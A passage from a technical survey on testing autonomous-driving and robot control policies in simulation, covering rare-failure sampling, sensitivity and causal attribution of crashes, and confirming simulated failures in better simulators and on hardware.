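| Mountain car | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing policy A | About 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | About 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

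The full method had the lowest error on all six tasks, but the gradients alone don't explain this. Without neural-network warping, the gradient-based method had lower error than multilevel splitting on four tasks and higher error on two. Adding the warping reduced the error on all six, by about half or more on five.

For the racing policies, a renderer blocked the gradient, so the team fitted a surrogate model of the reward and differentiated that. The real simulator still determined the outcomes. These two policies also show why estimating the probability of failure is useful. One had a disastrous run about 2.6 times as often as the other, but a test of average performance would not have distinguished them because their average rewards were almost identical, at 903 and 899.

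The advantage of these methods grows as failures get rarer. On the test function, plain sampling was more efficient for failure probabilities above about 1 in 1,000. If a policy fails that often, a tester can skip the gradients and run more simulations.

All of these estimates also depend on the prior. If the standard deviation of d in the car example is 1.2 instead of 1, the crash probability rises from about 3 to 43 in 100,000. Drawing more samples from the wrong prior would not reveal the error. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions could make engineers overconfident.

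### Sampling with a cheap surrogate

Hundreds of thousands of simulations may be too many for a detailed simulator. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, run MALA on a cheap, differentiable surrogate and use the accurate model only on the resulting samples. They weight the prior by

exp(−ℓ tanh(h))

where h is the surrogate's safety score, which is negative for failures, and ℓ sets the strength of the weighting. The accurate model decides which samples really fail, and importance weights correct for the sampling. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, scenarios that look safe to the surrogate keep some chance of selection.

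The method has so far been tested only on engineering problems such as beams and heat flow, with failure probabilities mostly between 1% and 5%. In a problem with 1,000 parameters, the error in the estimated failure probability was about 64% with the surrogate alone and about 20% with the combined method. In a heat problem with 400 parameters, the error fell from 85% to 65% with fewer than 100 accurate runs.

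Two weaknesses matter for testing policies. First, a bias of about 2% remained in both problems, which Cheng and Doostan attribute to imperfect sampling by MALA. More runs of the accurate model don't remove it, so in the 1,000-parameter problem the method was clearly better than plain sampling only up to about 300 accurate runs. Second, failures that the surrogate misses are rare among the samples but carry large weights, so the estimate may look stable until one is sampled. In the 1,000-parameter problem, where ℓ was 2.36, such a failure can count up to 112 times as much as one that the surrogate predicts.

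This second weakness is serious for learned policies. The driving surrogates of Seyam and colleagues, described in the previous section, predicted only slightly more than half of the real policies' collisions on ordinary data.

### Finding failures, covering them and counting them

A failure-sampling method may find many failures, cover the different kinds, or estimate their probability. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* measures the first two separately. Its method, DiFS, uses no simulator gradients. It trains a diffusion model to produce disturbances, runs them in the simulator, and retrains the model on those that came closest to failure.

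Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated sample close by. To measure it, the team first collected 1,000 true failures per task with plain sampling. For a lunar lander that missed its landing pad with a probability of 5.6 in 10 million, this took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. The table includes adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures, and the cross-entropy method. The F-16 task has 1,200 scenario parameters and tests a system that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground.

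| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | None | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but covered almost none of the failures, because it had learned one reliable way to make the lander miss. A tester who looked only at the failure rate would have chosen the wrong method.

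These results also weaken the case that testers need gradients to sample in high dimensions. DiFS worked with 1,200 parameters and 100,000 simulations. However, the study includes no gradient-based method, and its results aren't comparable with those from Delecki and colleagues' lander task, which used different noise and a different definition of failure. A direct test would give HMC and DiFS the same simulator, prior and computing time.

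Researchers have since applied diffusion samplers to driving. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same measures of failure rate and coverage. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) puts a faster sampler of this kind inside a driving planner.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic trial so far, which tested a commercial self-driving truck's planner in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The disturbances were errors in the other vehicle's perceived position. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS in about 3%.

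Adaptive stress testing kept finding similar patterns of sensor error, with an average log-probability of −2,870. The errors that DiFS found averaged −1,491, so they were vastly more likely, though still rare. DiFS found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues judged four of them unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. The other five were failures of the planner. DiFS did much worse here than on the benchmark tasks, where at least two thirds of its samples led to failures on the lander and the F-16. One likely reason is that it had only 1,000 training runs instead of 100,000.

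These percentages are not the truck's crash rate, for which the only direct evidence is the 2,000 plain runs. None of those runs ended in a collision, so the tester can be 95% confident that the collision probability is below about 0.15%, or about one in 670 cut-ins. This limit applies only to the assumed sensor errors, which the team set as an upper bound on what a sensor should produce and did not measure on a real truck. To get a tighter estimate, the team would have to use importance sampling, weighting each collision by the ratio of its probability under the prior to its probability under the sampler. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator of this type with error guarantees for a finite number of runs.

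## Measuring sensitivity and attributing a failure to its causes

Warner and colleagues had only nine truck collisions to explain, so they could examine each one. A tester with hundreds of failures needs a faster way to find out what mattered in each. Derivatives are a natural place to start because one backward sweep computes the sensitivity to every input and component. But derivatives describe the effects of small changes to one run, and questions about causes usually involve larger changes. For example, a tester may want to know whether the crash would have happened with better brakes or a different policy.

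### What one backward sweep returns

Let λ(t) be the derivative of the final score with respect to the state at step t, which reverse mode computes on its way back to the start. As Shu and colleagues set out, the same sweep also gives the effect of any constant θ, such as road friction or a policy weight, as a sum over time steps:

dJ/dθ = Σ λ(t+1) ∂s(t+1)/∂θ

where ∂s(t+1)/∂θ is the immediate effect of θ on the next state. Software normally returns only the total, but a tester who keeps the terms separate can find out when θ mattered. To include observations and actions, the tester adds a correction of zero to each one and differentiates with respect to the corrections.

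In the two-car example, let b be the share of each commanded speed change that the car actually delivers, normally 1. The ego car's speed then follows

v(t+1) = v(t) + b k (g(t) − 10)

The table gives the sensitivities of the final gap at the crash, where d = 4 and k = 0.5. The plausible changes are illustrative assumptions.

| Input | Change in final gap per unit | Plausible change | Effect on final gap |
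|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's slowdown, d | −2.5 m per m/s | 1 m/s | −2.5 m |
| Ego car's starting speed | −2.5 m per m/s | 0.4 m/s | −1 m |
| Starting gap | −0.5 m per m | 2 m | −1 m |
| Error in gap measurement at 0 s | −1 m per m | 0.2 m | −0.2 m |
| Error in gap measurement at 1 s | −0.5 m per m | 0.2 m | −0.1 m |
| Error in gap measurement at 2 s | 0 | 0.2 m | 0 |
| Error in speed change at 0 s | −2 m per m/s | 0.1 m/s | −0.2 m |
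| Error in speed change at 1 s | −1 m per m/s | 0.1 m/s | −0.1 m |
| Brake effectiveness, b | +2 m per unit | 0.1 | +0.2 m |
| Policy gain, k | +4 m per unit | 0.25 | +1 m |

An error in the gap measurement at the start matters twice as much as one a second later, because the resulting speed error lasts two seconds instead of one. An error at two seconds comes too late to matter.

The raw sensitivities in the second column can't be compared because they have different units. Multiplying each by a plausible change puts them all in metres. If the inputs vary independently and the score is close to linear, the squares of these effects add up to the variance of the final gap. If we leave out the gain, the lead car's slowdown then accounts for about three quarters of the variance.

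The gain doesn't vary from one drive to the next, so its range in the table, 0.25, is the size of an adjustment an engineer might consider. This last row helps an engineer choose a repair, while the other rows help a tester judge which conditions are risky.

### A component that looks irrelevant in normal driving

With normal brakes, the final gap is 10 − 3d + kd, so its sensitivity to the gain k is d, as in the first section. In normal driving, the lead car doesn't slow down, so d and the sensitivity are both zero. An engineer who attributed risk at that point would rule out the gain as a cause. At the crash, the sensitivity is 4, and raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.75 leaves a gap of one metre. Splitting this sensitivity by time step shows that the whole effect comes from the policy's response at one second, when it first observes that the gap has shrunk.

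The same problem affects any component that acts only in an emergency, such as an automatic brake. The tester therefore has to compute sensitivities at the failure, or at several points on the way to it.

A repair based on the sensitivity at the failure can still be a bad one, because the sensitivity measures only the effect on the chosen score. In this example, the policy overcorrects, which makes the gap swing. The swings grow by a factor of √(1 + k) per second, where k is the gain, so they grow by about 22% per second with a gain of 0.5 and 32% with a gain of 0.75. The higher gain prevents a crash in the first three seconds but makes the car less stable afterwards, so an engineer would have to test the repair in longer rollouts.

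### Separating the physics from the policy

The direct and indirect paths can be used to divide a failure between the physics and the policy. At d = 4, the slowdown reduces the final gap by 12 metres along the direct path, and the policy's reaction restores 2 metres along the indirect path. The net loss of 10 metres equals the starting gap, so the cars touch.

The policy may still be at fault despite the positive 2 metres, because the split compares it with a car that never reacts. A policy with a gain of 0.75 would have restored 3 metres and avoided the crash. To decide whether the policy was at fault, the tester needs to compare it with a competent driver, as in the solvability tests described earlier.

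The indirect path includes the brakes as well as the policy. If the brakes deliver only half of each commanded speed change, the policy still commands a reduction of 2 m/s at one second, but the indirect path restores only 1 metre. A tester who attributed the indirect path to the policy alone would blame the policy for weak brakes.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, one of the methods examined by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, averages derivatives along a path instead of using a single point. If x describes the failed run and x̄ a safe run, called the baseline, the attribution to input j is

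(x_j − x̄_j) × average of ∂J/∂x_j along the straight line from x̄ to x

Integrating the derivatives helps when a component has reached its limit, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the ego car can't slow down by more than 1 m/s each second. At d = 4, the policy commands a reduction of 2 m/s but the car slows by only 1 m/s, and the simulated cars overlap by a metre. The ego car couldn't brake any harder if the lead car slowed down slightly more, so the derivative along the indirect path is zero, as if the policy had done nothing. Integrating from d = 0 to d = 4 gives −12 metres for the direct path and +1 metre for the indirect path, which is the distance the policy's braking saved.

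With 20 points on the path, the method takes 20 rollouts and 20 backward sweeps. In a simulator, the points are often realistic scenarios, such as a lead car that brakes half as hard. The attributions should add up to the difference in score between the two runs, a property called completeness. If they don't, the tester has used too few points or the score jumps somewhere along the path.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows explanations of the same crash, with d = 4 and k = 0.5, using three different safe runs as baselines and no limit on braking.

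| Safe run used as the baseline | Its final gap | Attributed to the slowdown | Attributed to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, k = 0.5 | 10 m | −10 m | 0 |
| No slowdown, k = 0.75 | 10 m | −9.5 m | −0.5 m |
| Slowdown of 4 m/s, k = 0.75 | 1 m | 0 | −1 m |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. In the first row, the gain is the same in both runs, so its attribution must be zero, even though changing the gain would have prevented the crash.

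*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The result covers methods that are complete and that treat non-interacting inputs separately, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. For moderately flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods aren't guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in one input. Increasing an input with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and an input with zero attribution may still affect it.

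The theorem is about the worst case, so many individual attributions may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues find the plain gradient more reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it.

### Sensitivity across many scenarios

Global sensitivity measures cover a whole distribution of scenarios. The best known are Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the score among its inputs. The first-order index of input x_i is

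S_i = Var(E[J | x_i]) / Var(J)

or the share of the variance that disappears, on average, once x_i is known. A second measure, the total index, also includes the input's interactions with other inputs.

In the two-car example, suppose d has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tester varies the gain around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gain's first-order index is zero and its total index is 0.16%, so a global analysis of ordinary traffic would also make the gain look unimportant. If the tester instead uses slowdowns from crashes, sampled from the failure distribution in the previous section, the gain accounts for 38% of the variance. The choice of scenarios matters more here than the choice between local and global methods.

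Standard estimates of Sobol indices use about N(p + 2) rollouts for p inputs. With N = 1,000 and 160 inputs, that is 162,000 rollouts. A derivative-based measure is much cheaper. It averages the squared derivative over the scenarios:

ν_i = average of (∂J/∂x_i)²

For independent, normally distributed inputs with standard deviation σ_i, the total index can't exceed σ_i² ν_i / Var(J). A thousand rollouts with backward sweeps give this bound for all 160 inputs at once, so a tester can rule out inputs that hardly matter. But in chaotic rollouts, a few enormous derivatives can make the bound too high to rule anything out. If the score jumps, the derivatives don't capture it and the bound no longer holds.

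### Running the scenario again with one factor changed

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the scenario again. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removed a pedestrian from the scene and compared the paths that six driving policies planned with and without the pedestrian. At the recorded speed, the share of plans that would hit the pedestrian's recorded path changed by at most 0.4 percentage points for any policy. Collisions depended mainly on how far each policy planned to drive. The plans hardly reacted to the pedestrian, so looking for a bad reaction would have missed the fault.

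In a long rollout, the tester must also find which moments mattered. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, do this without gradients. In one test, a policy for the video game Pong scored 21 in its usual simulator but 15 when the screen occasionally went black. They replaced the disturbed steps with ordinary ones in different combinations and calculated each step's average effect on the score, its Shapley value. Only two of the 15 blackouts had caused the loss, and one of them came 64 steps before the policy lost the point.

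To save computing time, the method first tests long stretches of the game and subdivides only those that affect the score. In the longest Pong test, it needed 156 rollouts. Removing the blackouts it ranked highest restored the full score in all ten repetitions, while removing those ranked highest by SHAP or by LIME, another common attribution method, never restored any of it. The method assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects don't cancel out, so a crash caused by many small errors would be harder to trace.

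The same team also tested learned simulators, where nobody knew the causes in advance. They corrected the highest-ranked steps until a simulated Pong game predicted the real outcome, which took 2.7 corrections on average. Ranking steps by the error in the predicted image instead took an average of 6.0 corrections, and the largest prediction errors were often harmless.

Kim and Park (2026) show in *IMPACT-VLA* why a tester has to rerun the whole loop. They studied a robot policy that receives two camera views, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. For each of 30 manipulation tasks, they split a successful run into phases and reran the task many times, replacing different combinations of inputs in different phases. They estimated a Shapley value for each input in each phase based on whether the policy still succeeded. They then compared the rankings from these values with rankings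 based on how much replacing an input changed the policy's immediate action.

When Kim and Park removed the highest-ranked inputs, closed-loop rankings, which use the derivative through the whole rollout, scored 0.81 at identifying critical inputs. Rankings based on the derivative of a single action scored 0.67, and random rankings scored 0.28. An input can change the next action a great deal without affecting the final result, and only the closed-loop derivative includes effects after that action. Kim and Park analyzed only tasks in which the policy normally succeeded, so their results don't show how well the method explains failures.

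### When another component takes over

Changing one factor can miss a real cause if something else would have produced the same failure. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1 m/s toward a person two metres away and should not come closer than 0.3 metres. The policy detects the person, but a faulty component suppresses braking, and the robot crosses the limit after 1.7 seconds. Turning the suppressor off does not prevent the failure, because another component speeds the robot up again as soon as it brakes, and it crosses the limit after 3.3 seconds.

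Ko uses a formal definition of an actual cause for such cases. The tester turns off the suppressor and holds the backup component at zero, its value in the original run. The robot then stops in time, so the suppressor counts as a cause. Its degree of responsibility is one half, because the test involves two components.

In this example, a derivative would identify the suppressor without a search for backups. Weakening the suppressor slightly slows the robot slightly, which changes its distance to the person even though the yes-or-no outcome stays the same. But the derivative with respect to the backup's strength is zero, because the backup is idle in the original run. The tester has to turn off the suppressor and differentiate again to find the second fault. Halving the backup's strength would then stop the robot about 1.5 metres from the person.

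Kim and Park found a similar pattern in the robot policy. When two inputs seemed to duplicate each other, removing the earlier one raised the later one's contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. An attribution from a single run can therefore underestimate a component that matters only when another fails.

### Correlated and indistinguishable causes

A common objection to attribution is that inputs that vary together can mislead it. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) trained simulated robots whose observations included misleading signals that resembled the robot's real state, and tried to identify the signals that the robot's actions could affect. Selecting signals by their gradients in a learned model often worked worse than using every signal. When they instead selected signals by randomizing the actions and checking which signals changed, performance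 matched that of a perfect selection in 11 of 12 settings.

A simulator with known equations avoids part of this problem, because its derivatives don't depend on correlations in recorded data. The tester still needs to know how the inputs are correlated, because this changes their combined effect. In the first table, the starting gap and the starting speed each have an effect of 1 metre. If they vary independently, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.9 metres, and with −0.8 it is 0.6 metres. There is no single correct way to divide the variance between two correlated inputs, so it's better to report their joint effect.

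Some causes cannot be told apart using only the car's motion. In the two-car example, b and k affect the rollout only through their product, so a cautious policy with good brakes (k = 0.5, b = 1) and a more forceful policy with weak brakes (k = 1, b = 0.5) produce the same motion in every scenario. A log of the policy's commands or a separate brake test would help distinguish them, but more recordings of the motion would not. Forward-mode sensitivities can reveal the problem, because the curves for b and k are constant multiples of each other.

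Neural networks have a similar ambiguity. In a network with ReLU units, an engineer can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing the policy. The derivatives with respect to the incoming weights then halve, and those for the outgoing weights double. Ranking individual weights by their derivatives is therefore partly arbitrary. Multiplying each derivative by its weight removes this particular ambiguity.

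### Plausible explanations that fail basic checks

An attribution can look convincing even if it has little to do with what a network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values and checked whether the highlighted areas changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the highlighted areas with those from normally trained networks.

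Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its images resembled those from an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, although the signs of the attributions changed. Someone looking only at the image could have mistaken it for a valid explanation.

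*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three attribution methods to neural networks that plan delivery routes. The methods were almost equally good at finding inputs that changed a decision, but they highlighted different kinds of input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further cases in which researchers found seemingly meaningful explanations in random networks.

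The physics in a simulator can make an attribution look plausible, as edges do in an image. If the ego car's gain were −0.5, so that it sped up as the gap closed, the slowdown's sensitivity would change only from −2.5 to −3.5, and the lead car's braking would still look like the main cause. A tester who randomizes the policy's weights should therefore check the indirect path separately, because the derivatives of the physics equations may barely change.

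### How sensitive learned controllers are

Sensitivity can also be a property of the controller as a whole. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate. If the distance between them grows from δ(0) to δ(t), the exponent is

(1/t) ln(δ(t) / δ(0))

for a very small initial distance and a long run. In the two-car example, it is ½ ln(1 + k), or 0.20 per second with a gain of 0.5 and 0.28 with a gain of 0.75. A car that never reacts has an exponent of zero.

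*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated Lyapunov exponents for policies trained with three algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. Without a controller, the exponent was zero in every task. In the walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion, even though the policies earned high rewards. In one example, two runs of a walking robot whose torso angles differed by 0.0005 degrees separated after about 50 steps and earned very different total rewards.

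In a chaotic system, blaming a fall at step 500 on the starting angle is correct but useless, since almost any tiny change at the start could have prevented the fall. It is more useful to attribute the fall to events in the last few dozen steps, a period too short for small differences to grow much. The tester can use the Lyapunov exponent to estimate how far back to look.

The training method can also affect sensitivity. In *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot either with simulator gradients or with PPO, a standard method that doesn't differentiate the simulator. They varied the stiffness and damping of the robot's contact with the ground. The policy trained with simulator gradients earned higher rewards under the best conditions, but its performance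 fell faster as conditions changed. The comparison covers only one robot, so it is modest evidence that simulator gradients produce more fragile policies.

### Checking simulator gradients against interventions

Very few studies have differentiated through an environment to explain a policy's failure and then tested the explanation by changing the supposed cause. Nachkov and colleagues instead use derivatives through the environment to improve the ego car's actions, and *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* uses them to estimate where a car should have been for its action to be right. A large difference between that estimate and the car's actual position suggests that the action was wrong but doesn't explain why the policy chose it.

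The closest test concerns training. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, trained drone policies that remember past observations. The gradient reaches this memory by two routes. One adjusts how the network summarizes its observations, and the other passes back through the drone's earlier movements. Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn during training, without changing the simulation, and measured how much worse the final policy tracked its target.

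The size of a route's gradient didn't predict how much harm blocking that route would do. When the policy could not observe its own speed, the movement route's gradient was more than twice as large as the summary route's, but blocking the summary route raised the final error by 26%, compared with 15% for the movement route. (In a second set of runs, the two increases were about equal.) With slightly noisy speed readings, blocking the summary route did no harm, even though its gradient was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient. One route's gradient can exceed the full gradient because the routes' contributions can partly cancel. The experiment measured how gradients affect learning, so it doesn't show how well they explain individual failures.

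A tester can check the attributions for any failure more directly by resetting the disturbance with the highest attribution to its value in a safe run and simulating the scenario again, then also resetting the next highest, and so on until the failure disappears. If the attribution ranking is useful, this should take fewer resets than choosing disturbances in random order or ranking them by size.

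In the two-car crash, the lead car's slowdown contributes −2 metres in the first second and −4 metres in each of the next two. Resetting only the first second should therefore leave a gap of 2 metres, and resetting only the last should leave 4 metres. The rollouts match these predictions exactly because the example is linear. In a nonlinear simulator, the difference between the predicted and actual gaps would show how far the attribution can be trusted for that failure.

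## Confirming failures in better simulators and on hardware

Every check described so far runs in the simulator that produced the failure. In the first section's example, the real car's brakes respond one second late, so the two cars touch once the slowdown d reaches 3.33 m/s, rather than 4 m/s as in the simulator. A tester who recreates the simulator's crashes on a test track will see a crash every time, because they all have a slowdown of at least 4 m/s. But if d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 93% of real crashes happen at slowdowns between 3.33 and 4 m/s, where the simulated cars don't touch.

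If the simulated brakes are instead slower than the real ones, the search reports crashes between 3.33 and 4 that the real car avoids. These false failures take time to check, but a replay on the real car exposes them. Missed failures are never replayed because the search doesn't find them, so confirming a high share of the reported failures is not evidence that the simulator misses few.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) measured both kinds of error by running 592 driving scenarios in a simple simulator and a detailed one. It tested two driving systems, each with its own pair of simulators. In one pair, the simple simulator used a bicycle model and gave the driving system the true positions of obstacles, as most differentiable driving simulators do. The detailed one, CARLA, simulated a laser scanner and rigid-body physics.

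The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, almost always because both runs were safe. Both runs failed in only 1.7% of scenarios. Of the failures in the cheap simulators, 6.5% and 9.3% also occurred in the detailed ones. The cheap simulators reproduced only 11.3% and 25.4% of the detailed simulators' failures. (The paper's text describes missed failures as the more common error, but these percentages imply that false failures were. Either way, the cheap simulators were poor at both tasks.)

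### How optimizers exploit a simulator's errors

A search for failures tends to pick out scenarios where simulator errors make the outcome look worse than it is. Suppose the true smallest gap between two cars is 1.5 metres in each of 1,000 scenarios, and the simulator's error in that gap is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The simulated gap is about right in a typical scenario, but the lowest of the 1,000 will be about 1.6 metres too low, so a search for the smallest gap will probably report a crash that wouldn't happen in reality.

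Policy training, like a failure search, exploits simulator errors, but these errors make the policy look better rather than worse. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning finds tiny inaccuracies in a learned simulator and uses them to earn artificially high scores. A policy may therefore appear safest in the simulator it trained in, so it's best to search for its failures in a different one.

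*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives an extreme example of a learned simulator missing failures. Singh rebuilt a published neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot, trained it on the ten 20-second recordings released with it, none of which contained a fall, and trained walking policies inside it. The rebuilt models predicted falls in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. A failure search inside the learned model would have had almost no falls to find. Singh built the physics simulator by hand and did not test the policies on a real robot, so the comparison is between two models.

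Dawson and colleagues argue that the noise in RADIUM's sampler helps it avoid false failures caused by quirks of the simulator, which often occur only in a narrow range of scenarios. But the noise can also make the sampler miss real failures that occur in a narrow range, such as when a robot steps on the edge of a stone. Nor does noise help with a simulator error that affects every scenario, such as a missing brake delay.

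### False and hidden failures from smoothing

Smoothing the physics to obtain gradients adds errors of its own. Real friction holds a box still on a 10-degree slope when the friction coefficient is 0.5. A common smooth approximation makes the friction force proportional to tanh(v/v₀), where v is the sliding speed and v₀ is a small constant. This force is zero at rest, so the box has to slide before friction can hold it back. With v₀ = 0.1 m/s, the box creeps downhill at 3.7 cm/s, or 37 cm in ten seconds. A search for failures could report that a robot let the box slide off a tray when a real box would have stayed put.

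Softer contact can also hide a failure. If an object of mass m hits a spring-like surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is v√(km). For a 1 kg object at 1 m/s and a stiffness of a million newtons per metre, the peak force is 1,000 newtons. Making the surface a hundred times softer reduces it to 100 newtons, so an object that breaks at 500 newtons would survive in the softer simulation.

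Smoothing is one source of the fidelity gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists others, including wrong physical parameters, the time-stepping method, and variations in a robot's power supply.

### A confirmation procedure

A tester can confirm a failure in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Turn off any smoothing and rerun the scenario in the original simulator.
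2. Replay it in a more detailed simulator, preferably one with a different physics engine.
3. Make small random changes to the scenario and count how often the policy still fails.
4. Recreate the scenario on hardware if a failure there can't hurt anyone, for example with a small vehicle or a soft obstacle.
5. Report how many failures entered each stage and how many the stage confirmed.

The policy should run in closed loop at every stage, because replaying the ego car's recorded actions prevents the car from responding to differences between the simulators. The two simulators also have to run the same scenario. Sorokin and colleagues compared paths across simulators before testing, because a pedestrian starting to walk half a second late could be enough to change the outcome.

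The third step needs care when the search stopped at the first collision, as recommended earlier. In the two-car example, that crash is at d = 4, on the boundary of the failure region. If a test driver can reproduce the slowdown only with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, half of the track tests will end without a crash even if the simulator is perfect. At d = 4.5, about 95% will end in a crash, so it's better to move the scenario slightly further into the failure region before testing it on hardware.

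Small changes are also necessary because exact replay may be impossible. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compared different releases of the same simulator. For a double pendulum balanced on a cart, the results differed after the first step by at most 2 parts in 10¹⁶, which is rounding error. That difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps, although the physics had not changed. If a chaotic failure doesn't recur in a second simulator, the tester should try many nearby scenarios before rejecting the failure.

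*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a drone-testing study, usefully reports that four of the six faults found in simulation recurred in field tests, and that the other two involved differences in how the simulated and real drones handled flight boundaries and emergency behavior. With only six faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share confirmed runs from 22% to 96%. Another useful practice, from the experiment-planning framework *RoboFACTS* (2026), is to list the conditions for which the only evidence comes from simulation.

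To look for missed failures, the tester also has to replay some scenarios that were safe in the original simulator. If 100 randomly chosen ones are all safe in the better simulator, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such scenarios fail there.

### When the more detailed simulator is wrong

A detailed simulator can produce false failures too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies on standard simulated tasks. In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted a failure.

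The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision code of PhysX, a widely used physics engine. The engine typically calculated an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the thin basket wall when the two were not touching, then pushed them apart in one step. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a sudden movement like this.

To find out which movements had changed the outcome, Zhou and colleagues replayed each episode exactly, with the same robot commands, except that they limited how fast the engine could push objects apart. On the can task, 18 of the policy's 23 failures became successes, as did 13 of the 22 failed demonstrations from the benchmark's own scripts.

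The limit caused other problems when it stayed on during new runs, lowering the policy's success rate on another basket task from 87.5% to 50%. Correcting the collision threshold was a better fix. It raised the number of successes in 100 new episodes from 89 to 98 and removed the sudden movements.

Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket without a robot. The can flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo, which uses softer contact by default. With stiffer contact, the MuJoCo figure rose to 42%. So softer contact doesn't always add false failures, and a failure that also appears in a more detailed simulator may still be false. Testers should look for physically impossible jumps in speed and rerun suspicious failures, changing one solver setting at a time.

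### RADIUM's small car

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM's predictions on a one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake two others using a depth camera. Its controller combined a planned path, a rule for avoiding the car ahead and a neural network. Scenarios that RADIUM found to cause failures in simulation also caused failures on the real car. After RADIUM repaired the policy and searched again, the real car avoided a crash in the worst scenario from the new search. The team gave individual scenarios as examples and did not report what share of the predicted failures recurred on the real car.

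They also ran both policies on hardware in 20 scenarios drawn at random from the prior.

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures on hardware | 95% interval for the hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% of 1,000 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9% to 49% |
| Repaired | 0.6% of 1,000 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.1% to 25% |

The improvement is well established in simulation but not on hardware. The repaired policy failed a fifth as often in the hardware trials, but that amounts to only four fewer failures. If the repair had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The team would need roughly 50 hardware trials per policy to have a good chance of confirming a true drop from 25% to 5%.

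The hardware results are stronger evidence that the simulator understated the risk. If the original policy's real failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would occur only about 0.15% of the time. The simulator was still useful for finding failures and choosing a repair, but the real failure rate was probably at least twice the simulated 4.4%.

In a second demonstration, Dawson and colleagues had small wheeled robots play hide and seek. Hiders following paths from the failure search evaded the seekers until the team improved the seekers' paths. These robots followed planned paths instead of a learned policy, so the result is less relevant here.

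### Failures found in a learned scene

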